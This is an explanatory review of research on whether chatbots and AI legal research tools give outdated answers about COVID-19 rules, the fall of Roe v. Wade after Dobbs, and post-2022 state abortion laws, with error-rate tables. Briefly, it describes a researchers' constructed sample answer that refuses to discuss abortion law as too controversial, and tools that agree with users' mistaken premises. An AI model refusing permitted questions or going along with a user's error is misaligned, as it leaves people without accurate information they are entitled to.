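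Wang and colleagues attribute only one specific failure to the date of the training data, which is that neither version of ChatGPT could describe the Omicron variant. The WHO received the first report of Omicron on November 24, 2021, about two months after the data ended. ChatGPT 4.0 did list earlier variants and discuss possible mutations. The other weaknesses have no obvious connection with dates. For example, both versions were vague about drug doses, and ChatGPT 4.0 gave little useful help to a person worried about hurting their partner.

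Much of the inaccuracy seems to have had causes other than outdated information. Wang and colleagues give September 2021 as the knowledge cutoff for both versions, yet ChatGPT 4.0 scored 0.68 points higher on accuracy than ChatGPT 3.5, which fell 1.53 points short of a perfect score. The better model therefore closed about 44% of the gap without newer information. Outdated answers may account for some of the rest, but the study does not sort errors by cause.

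One question, about what to do if you have COVID-19 symptoms, came close to the rules on conduct. Wang and colleagues judged both versions' answers as good as the WHO's. This is weak evidence that the model was up to date. They submitted the study in June 2023, nine months before the CDC dropped its isolation advice, so an answer based on 2021 text could still match official advice. The WHO also doesn't set national entry rules, so questions from its website were unlikely to show whether ChatGPT would say that Britain had abolished the locator form.

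Two other tests provide even less evidence about whether models kept outdated rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health* compared ChatGPT's answers on vaccination myths with WHO material from late 2020, which is older than the model's cutoff. *Medical knowledge of ChatGPT in public health* reports satisfactory marks on multiple-choice questions about COVID-19, but answering questions about the disease correctly doesn't show whether a model can identify which rules have ended.

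### Replies to patients

A test with patients' messages gives a clearer example of missing information. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) chose ten messages that patients had sent to primary care doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in March 2023 and reworded them to protect privacy. They generated replies with ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and two models of their own, then asked four doctors to rate these and the real replies.

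One patient had just tested positive for COVID-19 and had a cough, a dry throat, tiredness and a small headache. The patient asked what else would help. The real doctor asked when the symptoms had started, because patients must start Paxlovid, an antiviral drug available since December 2021, within five days of their first symptoms. Neither ChatGPT reply mentioned the drug, an omission that could have mattered to a real patient.

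Liu and colleagues suggest the September 2021 cutoff as a possible reason that ChatGPT left out Paxlovid, and it is a likely one because the drug did not become available until three months later. But this was a single message, and a chatbot may also leave out prescription drugs that appear in its training data. Asking ChatGPT directly about Paxlovid would have helped to separate the two explanations. The doctors generally liked ChatGPT's replies, and those from ChatGPT 4 ranked first or tied for first on six of the ten messages, so a high average rating can hide an omission like this.

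In another example from the study, a patient traveling to Mexico asked for medicine in case of diarrhea, and one of the generated replies chose the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Liu and colleagues present this as out of step with the CDC's 2024 travel guide, which recommends azithromycin as an alternative to fluoroquinolones, the class of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin. By that description, the guide does not rule out ciprofloxacin, so it is debatable whether the reply was outdated.

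The researchers then looked for the cause in the roughly 500,000 hospital messages and replies they had used to train their own models. Some doctors had not followed the guidelines when recommending antibiotics. Some patients had asked for a particular drug because they had taken it before or were allergic to azithromycin. The messages were recent, dating from January 2022 to February 2023, so a model can evidently learn departures from official guidance from new text as well as old.

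### Attitudes that moved during the pandemic

Opinions and moods changed while the rules were still in force, and studies of tweet classifiers give a rough idea of how fast. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort tweets, for instance by the writer's view of vaccines. If it does worse on later tweets, people have probably begun to write about the subject differently.

Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020. They trained each classifier on 1,600 labelled tweets from about a year and tested it on later ones. Scores fell by more than 20% over three years, mostly within ten months, and dropped especially sharply in early 2020. The people labelling the tweets agreed with each other less often in mid-2020, so some tweets may simply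 have become harder to judge.

Müller and Salathé then compared a classifier left unchanged since August 2018 with versions they retrained every 90 days. They measured the average view of vaccines on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). By October 2020, the unchanged version of FastText, a simple classifier, put the average 0.3 points higher than the retrained versions did and had completely missed a fall in support. The unchanged BERT classifier made a smaller error of the same kind.

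Those older classifiers had seen no pandemic tweets, so they can't show how much changed between phases of the pandemic. Sosea, Pham and colleagues (2021) studied that directly in *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19*, using 2,847 tweets from January 2020 to June 2021. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the share of tweets expressing fear fell by about 10 percentage points, while the share expressing sadness rose by about 12. The researchers suggest that fear turned to sadness as people got used to lockdown.

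They also trained one classifier on tweets from the first six months and another on an equal number of tweets from the last six, then tested both on other tweets from the last six. The early classifier scored 0.600 out of 1 and the late one 0.633. The gap was much wider for anticipation (0.485 against 0.631), probably because people in 2021 were looking forward to different things, such as vaccination.

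How quickly such classifiers go out of date depends on more than elapsed time. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers of vaccine opinions on five collections of tweets, comparing training on the earliest 70% and testing on the latest 20% with mixing the dates at random. In a collection from November and December 2020, just after the first vaccine announcement, BERT scored 79.2 out of 100 with mixed dates and 63.3 with dates in order. In a collection from November 2020 to April 2022, the scores were 54.4 and 52.5. Two of the five collections showed little or no drop overall.

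Part of the larger gap arises because mixing the dates sometimes put nearly identical tweets in both the training and test sets, which made the test easier. But some errors reflect real changes in the rules. A model trained only on earlier tweets could easily misclassify a tweet complaining that "vaccine passes" limited freedom of movement, because most of its training tweets predated the passes.

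These studies measure changes in how people wrote, and none of them tested models' advice. But they do show that the opinions a model could learn from the pandemic were inconsistent. ChatGPT's training data included both the alarm of early 2020 and the 2021 arguments over vaccine passes, and in the TimeLMs tweets, "mask" became less common in everyday complaints while mask rules were still in force.

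### Few recorded cases, and no direct retest

There appears to be no published case of a chatbot presenting rules on masks, distancing, tests or travel checks as current after they had ended. Travel advice seems the most likely place to find one. *Can a robot book your holiday?*, a test of five chatbots by the British consumer group Which?, found mistakes based on out-of-date information, but its leading examples are "terrible" hotels and an insurance provider that doesn't exist.

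Some recorded errors involve too little caution. *Artificial intelligence models for pre-travel consultation and advice* indicates that ChatGPT did not specifically mention COVID-19 vaccination to travelers, perhaps because the vaccine isn't a traditional part of travel advice. If so, its answers resembled advice from before 2020 more than advice from the pandemic. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) lists a case in which ChatGPT wrongly told a traveler that he didn't need a visa for Chile. That error had nothing to do with COVID-19, and the OECD does not attribute it to old training data.

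The lack of reported cases doesn't show that chatbots got the lifted rules right. Someone who takes an unnecessary test or wears an unnecessary mask loses little and has no reason to report it, unlike a passenger turned away at an airport. Most conversations with chatbots are also private. A fair test would have involved asking the 2022 and 2023 versions about each rule in the table after it ended, but nobody seems to have published one.

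No retest of this kind from 2025 or 2026 was found either. The newest models were trained on data that extends well past March 2024, so they could have learned that all these rules ended. They could still give the old rule if older text outweighed newer text, or if they misapplied a current document. Two recent studies of medical guidelines in general give some idea of these risks.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a guideline differed from an earlier version. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping sharply at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suspect that newer recommendations appear less often in training text. This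 could also be true of later COVID-19 guidance, since people wrote an enormous amount about the rules of 2020 and 2021. But news outlets also covered the end of those rules widely, so the imbalance may be smaller than for an ordinary guideline.

Supplying the new text helps, but models still make mistakes with it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of 1,709 changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Full application was a strict standard, and 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct. Many of the errors examined in a smaller model were missing details or conditions, and only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. With the CDC's 2024 advice, a comparable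 mistake would be to tell people they can go out once they feel better, without adding that they should have been improving and free of fever for 24 hours and should take extra care for the next five days.

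## Did models say Roe v. Wade was still the law after 2022?

Answers about the federal abortion right are easier to grade than answers about pandemic rules because a single ruling replaced one legal test with another. The Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on June 24, 2022, so any later answer that treats *Roe v. Wade* or *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current federal law is outdated.

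The best-documented answers of this kind come from two products for lawyers, which applied *Casey* well after *Dobbs* even though they could search for newer material. There is much less evidence about the original ChatGPT.

### What the three rulings held

In *Roe* (1973), the Court held that the constitutional right to privacy includes a right to abortion. States could not ban abortion to protect fetal life before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. The Court also set different rules for each trimester of pregnancy.

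*Casey* (1992) kept the right to abortion and the viability line but replaced the trimester rules with the undue burden test. Under that test, a restriction was unconstitutional if its purpose or effect was to put a substantial obstacle in the way of a woman seeking an abortion before viability. The Court applied it to a Pennsylvania law, upholding a 24-hour waiting period and striking down a requirement that married women notify their husbands.

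*Dobbs* concerned a Mississippi law that generally banned abortion after 15 weeks of pregnancy, several weeks before viability. Five justices voted to overrule both earlier cases. Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold the Mississippi law without going that far, and three justices dissented. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, the Court held that the Constitution does not create a right to abortion and that rational-basis review now applies to abortion laws. Under this test, courts presume that a law is valid and uphold it if the legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate interest. The Court listed respect for prenatal life at all stages of development as one such interest. Under the federal Constitution, states may therefore ban or allow abortion, and some protect it under their own laws.

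A model that still applies *Casey* would wrongly answer that a state cannot ban abortion at 15 weeks. It would correctly answer that a state can require a 24-hour wait, but only because the old and current tests both allow one. A grader who checked only the yes or no would miss the outdated reasoning in the second answer.

### What ChatGPT said in 2022 and 2023

The original ChatGPT could have learned that the Court had agreed in May 2021 to hear *Dobbs*, but not how the case ended. If someone had asked it in December 2022 whether the Constitution protected abortion, it would probably have said yes. No dated transcript of such an answer was found. A convincing transcript would show the date, the model version and the whole conversation, because users can steer a chatbot towards a particular reply. It would also include several attempts, since ChatGPT's answers vary.

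Two tests by journalists provide indirect evidence. In 2023, SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, asked ChatGPT 50 questions, and it got 21 right. ChatGPT gave adequate summaries of landmark cases such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, but it got the results of a 2020 copyright ruling and a 2021 antitrust ruling badly wrong. Both rulings predate its training cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain these errors. *Roe* is also a landmark case, so ChatGPT could probably have described it well as the law stood in 2021.

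PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, reported in May 2023 that almost every ChatGPT response to its test included a warning that the model's knowledge ended in September 2021. The chatbot still confused a new bill linked to Florida Governor Ron DeSantis with an old one, and it misjudged a claim about the RESTRICT Act, a bill it had no information about. If ChatGPT treated abortion questions the same way, many users got outdated information about the law along with a warning. But PolitiFact asked it to rate claims in the news, which may have prompted the warning more often than a plain question about constitutional rights would.

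Llama 2 could plausibly have given outdated answers too. Its training data contained at most three months of text about the ruling, and Zhao and colleagues found that its answers on other subjects lagged by about three years. None of the sources records what it said about *Roe*.

### Two legal tools that applied Casey after Dobbs

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States. In one answer, LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, presented *Casey*'s undue burden test as current law. The correct standard was rational-basis review.

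This answer came from a pilot run, which the researchers left out of their reported results. They don't give the answer's exact date, but LexisNexis introduced the tool in October 2023 and the researchers registered their main study on March 22, 2024. The answer therefore came between 15 and 21 months after *Dobbs*.

In a second reported case, Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches articles by the company's own lawyers, stated that the undue burden test applies to state abortion regulations before viability. It cited three articles in support. All three discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

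Both examples are reliable evidence that the tools gave these answers, since legal experts recorded and graded them. They are much weaker evidence of how often the tools make this mistake, because each is a single answer and the same tool may reply differently next time. The main study also included the question "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The researchers had tried only this one of the study's questions on a tool before registering the study, so they may have had reason to expect trouble with it. The wording also suggests that the standard still applies, which may encourage a model to agree.

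### How a tool with access to Dobbs can still answer from Casey

These tools first search a database for documents, usually choosing those whose text most closely resembles the question. A language model then receives the question and the selected text and writes an answer. Either step can introduce outdated law into the answer.

A question about undue burden uses *Casey*'s own vocabulary, so it closely resembles thirty years of opinions that explained and applied the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 2,000 passages applying the test and 100 reporting its end, and that all of them match the question equally well. If the search picks ten passages without regard to date, the probability that none of them reports the change is about

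(2,000/2,100)¹⁰ ≈ 61%.

Picking 50 passages would lower this to about 9%, but the model would then typically get two or three passages about the change and more than 45 about the old test. It would have to work out that one later Supreme Court ruling outweighs all the earlier opinions, rather than go by the majority of the text.

The error in the Lexis+ AI answer is subtler. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but took the undue burden test from that opinion's description of *Casey*. Shepard's, the LexisNexis system that marks whether later courts have undermined a case, gave *Reynolds* a positive mark. That mark applied to *Reynolds* as a whole and didn't show whether the precedents discussed in the opinion were still valid. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the answer met that standard in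 a narrow sense because its link led to a real case. To find the error, a lawyer would have had to open *Reynolds*, see that the test came from *Casey*, and know or check that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*.

The search seems to have worked better for Ask Practical Law AI, since it returned articles that discussed the change. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool retrieved, but not which parts of them reached the model. The model may have received only paragraphs that explained the old test, or it may have received the paragraphs about the change and still written the old rule. They note that a model may have been trained on far more text supporting a general rule than its search returns against it, and may follow its training. This would fit the earlier finding that models do worse when a supplied text contradicts what they have learned.

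A filter for overruled cases can make errors harder to spot. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, repeatedly stated rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect the tool writes its answer first and adds citations afterwards, hiding any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the reader would get the outdated rule without the citation that could have shown that it was outdated.

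### How often the tools gave false answers

For the main study, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to the three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which answered without looking anything up. They ran Westlaw's tool in May 2024 and the others in March and April. They counted an answer as false or misleading if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no sources for its key statements. A fourth person rescored 48 answers without seeing the original scores and gave the same score 85% of the time.

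The lower half of the table shows what contributed to the false answers. Its columns add up to more than 100% because one answer could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| False or misleading | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Share of the false answers involving:* | | | |
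| failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three tools gave false answers less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is misleading, however, because it often gave no usable answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were false.

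The share of false answers was slightly higher for the 70 questions that depended on place or time, but this group is a poor measure of how often tools give outdated law. Only ten of the questions concerned recent changes in the law. Another 30 came from Supreme Court cases decided between 2000 and 2019, ten were about disagreements between federal appeals courts, and 20 were about the local rules of particular trial courts. A tool could do badly on the group because it confused one jurisdiction with another.

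By a rough estimate, sources that did not apply led to false answers in 6% to 8% of all answers, which is their share of each tool's false answers multiplied by that tool's rate of false answers. Outdated sources probably affected fewer, because this category includes cases from the wrong court or about the wrong statute as well as overruled cases. However, some errors involving old law may count as reasoning errors instead, such as when a tool misreads an article that reports the change.

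Other examples from the study resemble the *Casey* answers. Lexis+ AI described a California precedent on searching cars, *In re Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. It also presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as valid and cited the decision that struck it down. Both times, the tool found the right document but got the court's decision wrong.

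A grader needs the date of each answer because the law can change. Ask Practical Law AI stated that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That was wrong in the spring of 2024, because the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June, so much the same answer would have been right by the summer.

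The researchers chose difficult questions, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The results also don't cover the new version of its tool that LexisNexis released after the tests.

### Do models know which cases have been overruled?

A model without access to outside sources can know that a precedent has been overruled only if it learned this in training. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models for the year in which the Supreme Court explicitly overruled each of 279 of its earlier decisions, and accepted only the exact year. They also asked the same question about 1,000 cases that the Court had never overruled, where the right response was to reject the premise or at least not give a year.

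| Model | Wrong year | Wrong year, after three worked examples | Gave a year for a case never overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 97% | 98% | 3% |

These high error rates don't show that the models would have called the old cases current law, because the question stated that the Court had overruled the case. Someone checking a precedent mostly needs to know whether it has been overruled, and the exact year matters less. Training cutoffs also explain very little of the error, since the Court overruled most of these cases decades before any of the cutoffs.

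The results probably also overstate how hard questions about *Roe* are for models. Across all the study's Supreme Court questions, three of the four models did much better on the most prominent tenth of cases, and few American cases are better known than *Roe*. But the models did worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions, and Dahl and colleagues conclude that a model's best knowledge may lag several years behind the law. Both patterns apply to a well-known ruling issued just before a model's cutoff.

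The last column of the table shows the risk of leading questions. GPT-3.5 gave an overruling year for 82% of the cases that the Court had never overruled. If a user had asked it when the Court overruled *Roe*, it might well have named a year even if it had learned nothing about *Dobbs*. Llama 2's good score is partly misleading, because in a related test it often avoided a false premise by claiming that a real case or judge did not exist. A fair test of the *Roe* question would need neutral wording, such as "What does federal constitutional law say about state abortion bans?"

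Newer models have done better on a task that tests reading more than memory. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which one case overruled the other. The models were given the full text of the overruling opinions, half of which were longer than about 17,600 words. They first had to name every case that the opinion overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while the other three models scored between 1% and 33%.

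In the second task, the models were given the names of both cases and had to say whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and answered "no" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. In the third task, the models had to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Both got every answer right, but they only needed to compare the dates.

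GPT-5 scored 82% on the first task for opinions from 1954 onward and 35% for those from before 1882. *Dobbs* belongs to the easier period, but it overruled two cases, and a model that named only *Roe* would have failed under the study's rules. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for *Dobbs* separately. Models can summarize it correctly when they have the text. *Translating Legalese* (2023) includes a summary, apparently written by a language model, that correctly reports the Court's view that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion.

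A legal research tool also has to do more than recognize when an opinion overrules a case. Lexis+ AI retrieved *Reynolds*, which applies *Casey* and could not mention a ruling that came later. The tool has to connect that opinion with *Dobbs*, a separate document that its search may not have returned.

### Constructed answers and current models

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, wrote a sample answer that makes the same error. It replies "Yes" to the question of whether *Casey*'s test still controls challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. The researchers wrote all 18 answers in their trial themselves to show how their grading method works, so this reply is not evidence of how chatbots behave.

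The method helps explain why tools can miss outdated law. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that graders should check whether a source exists, supports the claim, applies in the right place, is still current and has the legal force that the answer gives it. Their invented *Casey* answer cites a real case that is clearly on topic, but it fails because the ruling is no longer current. They also fail an answer that declines to discuss abortion law because the subject is controversial, since a clear answer is available. Their example of a good answer says that *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* and *Casey* and adds that state law may differ.

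None of these tests measured how the models on sale at the end of 2026 answer the *Roe* question. SCOTUSblog repeated its 50 questions more than two years after its first test and found that many of ChatGPT's answers were more nuanced and included important details missing in 2023. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what ChatGPT says about *Roe*. The newest models very probably answer a direct question correctly, because their training data runs to June 2026, four years after *Dobbs*, and people have written about that ruling extensively.

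Models may be less reliable when a question doesn't mention *Roe*, *Casey* or *Dobbs*. For example, a model that describes *Dobbs* correctly when asked about it might still use the undue burden test when asked for an argument against a clinic regulation. Earlier tests on other subjects found that models can give an older fact by default even when they can produce the newer one. Researchers would have to ask the same model both kinds of question to find out whether this happens with abortion law.

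## How accurately do models describe state abortion law since Dobbs?

To describe state abortion law accurately, a model needs information about what each state did after *Dobbs*, as well as about the ruling itself. *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) includes an AI answer to the question "Is abortion still legal?" that began "Yes, abortion is still legal in the United States" and went on to describe waiting periods and parental notification. The paper had raters mark the states where this answer was correct, because it was right in most of the country but wrong in states with bans.

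Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran the two most systematic tests of models' answers about state abortion law. Models often got the law wrong, and in the larger test they did worst on states with bans or early limits. Recent legal changes explain only some of these errors.

### Why one ruling led to so many changes

Some states had passed trigger bans, laws written to take effect if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*. Others had never repealed their bans from before 1973, such as Wisconsin's 1849 law, and courts had to decide whether these applied again. Haussler (2026), in *Confronting Reproductive Abuse*, counts thirteen states that have completely banned abortion since *Dobbs*.

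Opponents of the bans then sued, mostly under state constitutions. A judge can issue an injunction, an order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the case continues, and a higher court can lift it. In the autumn of 2024, courts struck down Georgia's ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy and reinstated it within a week. An injunction can also cover only some people. In August 2026, a federal judge narrowed an order against part of Idaho's ban to protect only the Boise provider who had sued, according to *Idaho's Abortion Ban Back in Effect to Protect Unborn Babies* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on the anti-abortion site LifeNews.

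Missouri voters added a right to reproductive freedom to the state constitution in November 2024, but a state supreme court ruling in May 2025 effectively brought a ban back. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, reports that the Wyoming Supreme Court struck down that state's limits on abortion in January 2026.

Smaller rules change even more often. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2026), an abortion-rights group, tracked nearly 1,000 state bills in 2025, of which more than 300 became law, though its count includes bills on fertility treatment and maternal care. Some changes end before anyone could train a model on them. *Repro Legal Helpline Report 2026* (Ling, Guichardo and colleagues, 2026), published by the abortion-rights legal group If/When/How, describes a May 2026 federal appeals court order that barred providers nationwide from prescribing the abortion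 drug mifepristone by telehealth. The order lasted about three days.

### North Dakota's three reversals

North Dakota passed a trigger ban in 2007, but a judge blocked it in the summer of 2022 before it took effect. Legislators passed a new ban in 2023. In September 2024, Judge Bruce Romanick struck it down as unconstitutionally vague and found that women have a right to seek an abortion until viability (Dubensky, 2025). The North Dakota Supreme Court denied the state's request to keep enforcing the ban during its appeal (Steurer, *North Dakota Supreme Court denies state's request to reinstate abortion ban*).

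On November 21, 2025, three of the North Dakota Supreme Court's five justices agreed that the state's abortion ban was unconstitutional. The state requires four votes to strike down a law, so the ban came back into force. It makes performing an abortion a felony, with up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but protects patients from prosecution (Associated Press, 2025).

North Dakota's abortion ban was still in place in October 2026, when a state anti-abortion group endorsed a November ballot measure that would require 60% of the vote for future constitutional amendments (LifeNews' *North Dakota Pro-Life Group Backs Constitutional Measure 1* (2026)). The measure would make the ban harder for voters to overturn but would not change the abortion law itself.

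| Period | Was a general ban in force in North Dakota? |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to April 2023 | No, because a judge had blocked the trigger ban |
| April 2023 to September 2024 | Yes |
| September 2024 to November 21, 2025 | No |
| Since November 21, 2025 | Yes |

Because North Dakota's abortion law has changed back and forth, an older model can be right about it when a newer one is wrong. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so the model could have learned that the state bans abortion. That answer became outdated in September 2024 and correct again in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, when abortion was legal there. If the model learned the law as it then stood, the answer it gives without looking anything up has been outdated since November 2025.

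### The pilot study

In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the abortion laws of three states. Alabama had a total ban, Pennsylvania allowed abortion until 24 weeks with many restrictions, and New Jersey set no gestational limit. The researchers based their six prompts, three about waiting periods and three about restrictions in general, on questions people had asked on Reddit. They entered each prompt three times per state and model, clearing the history between runs, and compared the 108 long answers with state statutes and with summaries from health policy and abortion-rights organizations.

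They judged 34% of the long answers incorrect and 45% incomplete. Incomplete answers were common for Pennsylvania (25 of 36) and Alabama (22 of 36), which have long lists of rules. New Jersey had few incomplete answers (2 of 36) but the most incorrect ones. In one, ChatGPT said the state requires a 24-hour wait before an elective abortion.

New Jersey has no such waiting period, so a recent change in the law can't explain the error. The model may have lacked information about New Jersey and stated a rule that is common elsewhere. Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait is one of the best-known examples because the Supreme Court upheld it in *Casey*.

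Only 19% of the sets of three answers were consistent. This understates how often Gemini gave the same information, because the researchers also counted a set as inconsistent if only the cited websites differed.

They also collected 72 answers in which the model could reply only yes or no, though neither reply was correct for some of the prompts. Two of the four questions asked whether a person must wait for a "DC", meaning dilation and curettage, which doctors perform for abortions and after miscarriages. When the answer depended on the reason for the procedure, the researchers accepted only a refusal to answer without more information. Both models scored 50% on Pennsylvania, the score a model would get by answering the two clear questions correctly and failing to challenge the two ambiguous ones.

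### The 50-state audit

The larger audit followed in March and April 2025. It put 126 yes-or-no questions about each state to an OpenAI model and a Gemini model, with and without search, and repeated each three times. About two thirds of the questions were about pregnancy after a sexual assault, and most of the others were about whether abortion was allowed at a given stage of pregnancy. A few covered travel to another state and abortion by telemedicine. The audit scored the answers against the laws in force in late April 2025.

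With search on, the models were right 74% of the time. OpenAI's model scored 77% and Gemini 70%. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of law:

| State law | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|
| No limit | 94% |
| Total ban | 61% |
| Limit at six weeks | 52% |

In states with six-week abortion bans, the models did barely better than guessing, since a coin toss would score about 50%. They also gave inconsistent answers to about 21% of questions.

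These figures come from an unfinished working notebook that still contains to-do notes, and there appears to be no published version. Its response counts range from 12,400 to 37,200 for the same set of questions, which would be consistent if some tables count each question once and others count all three attempts. It is harder to explain why the text gives 64% accuracy for strongly Republican states and 90% for strongly Democratic ones, while the table beside it gives 54% and 84%. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but the exact percentages may change if the researchers publish the study.

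The pattern is also the reverse of the pilot's, in which Alabama had the most correct answers and New Jersey the fewest. The questions may explain the difference. The pilot asked whether waiting periods and restrictions exist, so "yes" was usually right for Alabama and wrong for New Jersey. The larger audit mostly asked whether a person could get an abortion, which usually reversed the correct answers. A tendency to say yes would produce both results, and the models in the larger audit answered yes to 78% of the questions with affirmative wording.

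### Did the errors follow recent changes?

OpenAI's model was right on only 11% of the North Dakota questions, its worst result for any state. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model must have given the wrong answer consistently, as it would if it treated the 2023 ban as still in force. If the model was GPT-4o, as in the pilot, its training data contained the ban but not the ruling that struck it down.

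The table sets North Dakota beside other states. The scores combine answers given with and without search.

| State | Main change before the audit | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | judge strikes down the ban, September 2024 | 11% | 48% |
| Wisconsin | judge rules that the 1849 law does not ban abortion, December 2023 | 24% | 53% |
| Missouri | voters approve a right to abortion, November 2024 | 46% | 53% |
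| Georgia | six-week limit falls and returns, autumn 2024 | 62% | 38% |
| Michigan | voters approve a right to abortion, November 2022 | 84% | 85% |
| West Virginia | ban since September 2022 | 36% | 52% |
| Mississippi | ban since July 2022 | 40% | 54% |
| Alabama | ban since June 2022 | 81% | 50% |
| New Jersey | no recent change to its lack of a limit | 95% | 95% |

The first three rows and Michigan are consistent with models missing recent changes. Both models did well on Michigan, probably because the vote came early enough for their training data to cover it. GPT-4o's training data, for example, ends about 11 months after the vote. Georgia is a poor test because a model that missed the whole episode would still have given the right limit.

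Exceptions to the bans are a likelier cause of low scores than recent changes in the law. West Virginia's and Mississippi's bans were more than two years old, yet OpenAI's model did worse on those states than on Missouri. Of the twelve states with total bans at the time, eight made no exception for rape, and the model scored between 74% and 82% on each. It scored between 36% and 71% on the four with an exception: West Virginia, Mississippi, Indiana and Idaho. These exceptions come with conditions, such as a deadline or a police report, and most of the questions were about assault. A model that had learned only that a state bans abortion would get many of those questions wrong.

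Recent changes can't explain Gemini's results either. It scored between 46% and 54% in all twelve ban states, whether or not they had exceptions. In California, where abortion has long been legal, the models were right on only 38% of the assault questions. The notebook suggests that differences in insurance coverage caused confusion, but errors in the question wording or the answer key could also explain the low score.

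The models answered every type of question less accurately when it began "Is it" than when it began "Can I". Affirmative wording raised the odds of a correct answer by 77% compared with negative wording, after adjusting for the state's policy, the type of question and the model. A person's knowledge of the law doesn't depend on how a question is worded, so the audit partly measured how well models handle forced answers.

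Search raised overall accuracy only from 72.5% to 73.5%. If missing information had been the main cause of the errors, search should have corrected most of them. Models may still be relying on outdated law, since a search can return old articles, and a state like North Dakota has plenty from each phase. The notebook doesn't report the effect of search by state, which would show whether it helped most where the law had just changed.

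The notebook compares states that voted on abortion rights in 2024 with the rest and finds no difference in average accuracy. But in several of the states that voted, including Colorado, Maryland and New York, the vote confirmed rights that people already had, so a model could miss the vote and still answer correctly.

North Dakota also had no abortion clinic during the audit, because its only one had moved to Minnesota in 2022. A model asked "Can I get an abortion in North Dakota?" could have answered no for that reason and been marked wrong on the law. Missed changes in the law are still the best explanation for the very low scores in North Dakota and Wisconsin, but they can't explain most of the errors nationwide. No comparable audit seems to cover the models on sale at the end of 2026, whose training data includes the November 2025 ruling.

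### Pills by mail

Search lowered the accuracy of answers about telemedicine from 82.5% to 65.5%. Only two of the questions for each state were about this subject, so the result rests on few prompts. The law is also hard to reduce to yes or no. Some states that protect abortion have passed shield laws, which reduce the legal risk for clinicians who prescribe pills to patients in states with bans. According to KFF's *The Intersection of State and Federal Policies on Access to Medication Abortion*, about one in four abortions take place through telehealth, and in about half of those, providers in shield states mail pills to people in states with bans or early limits.

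Whether that is legal is disputed. The Boston Globe's *Telehealth clinics help women defy abortion bans* describes a New York doctor who faces a felony charge in Louisiana and a $100,000 fine in Texas, but whom New York's shield law has protected from extradition. A search on the subject can therefore return two accurate pages, one reporting that people in Louisiana get pills by mail and another reporting that supplying them is a crime there.

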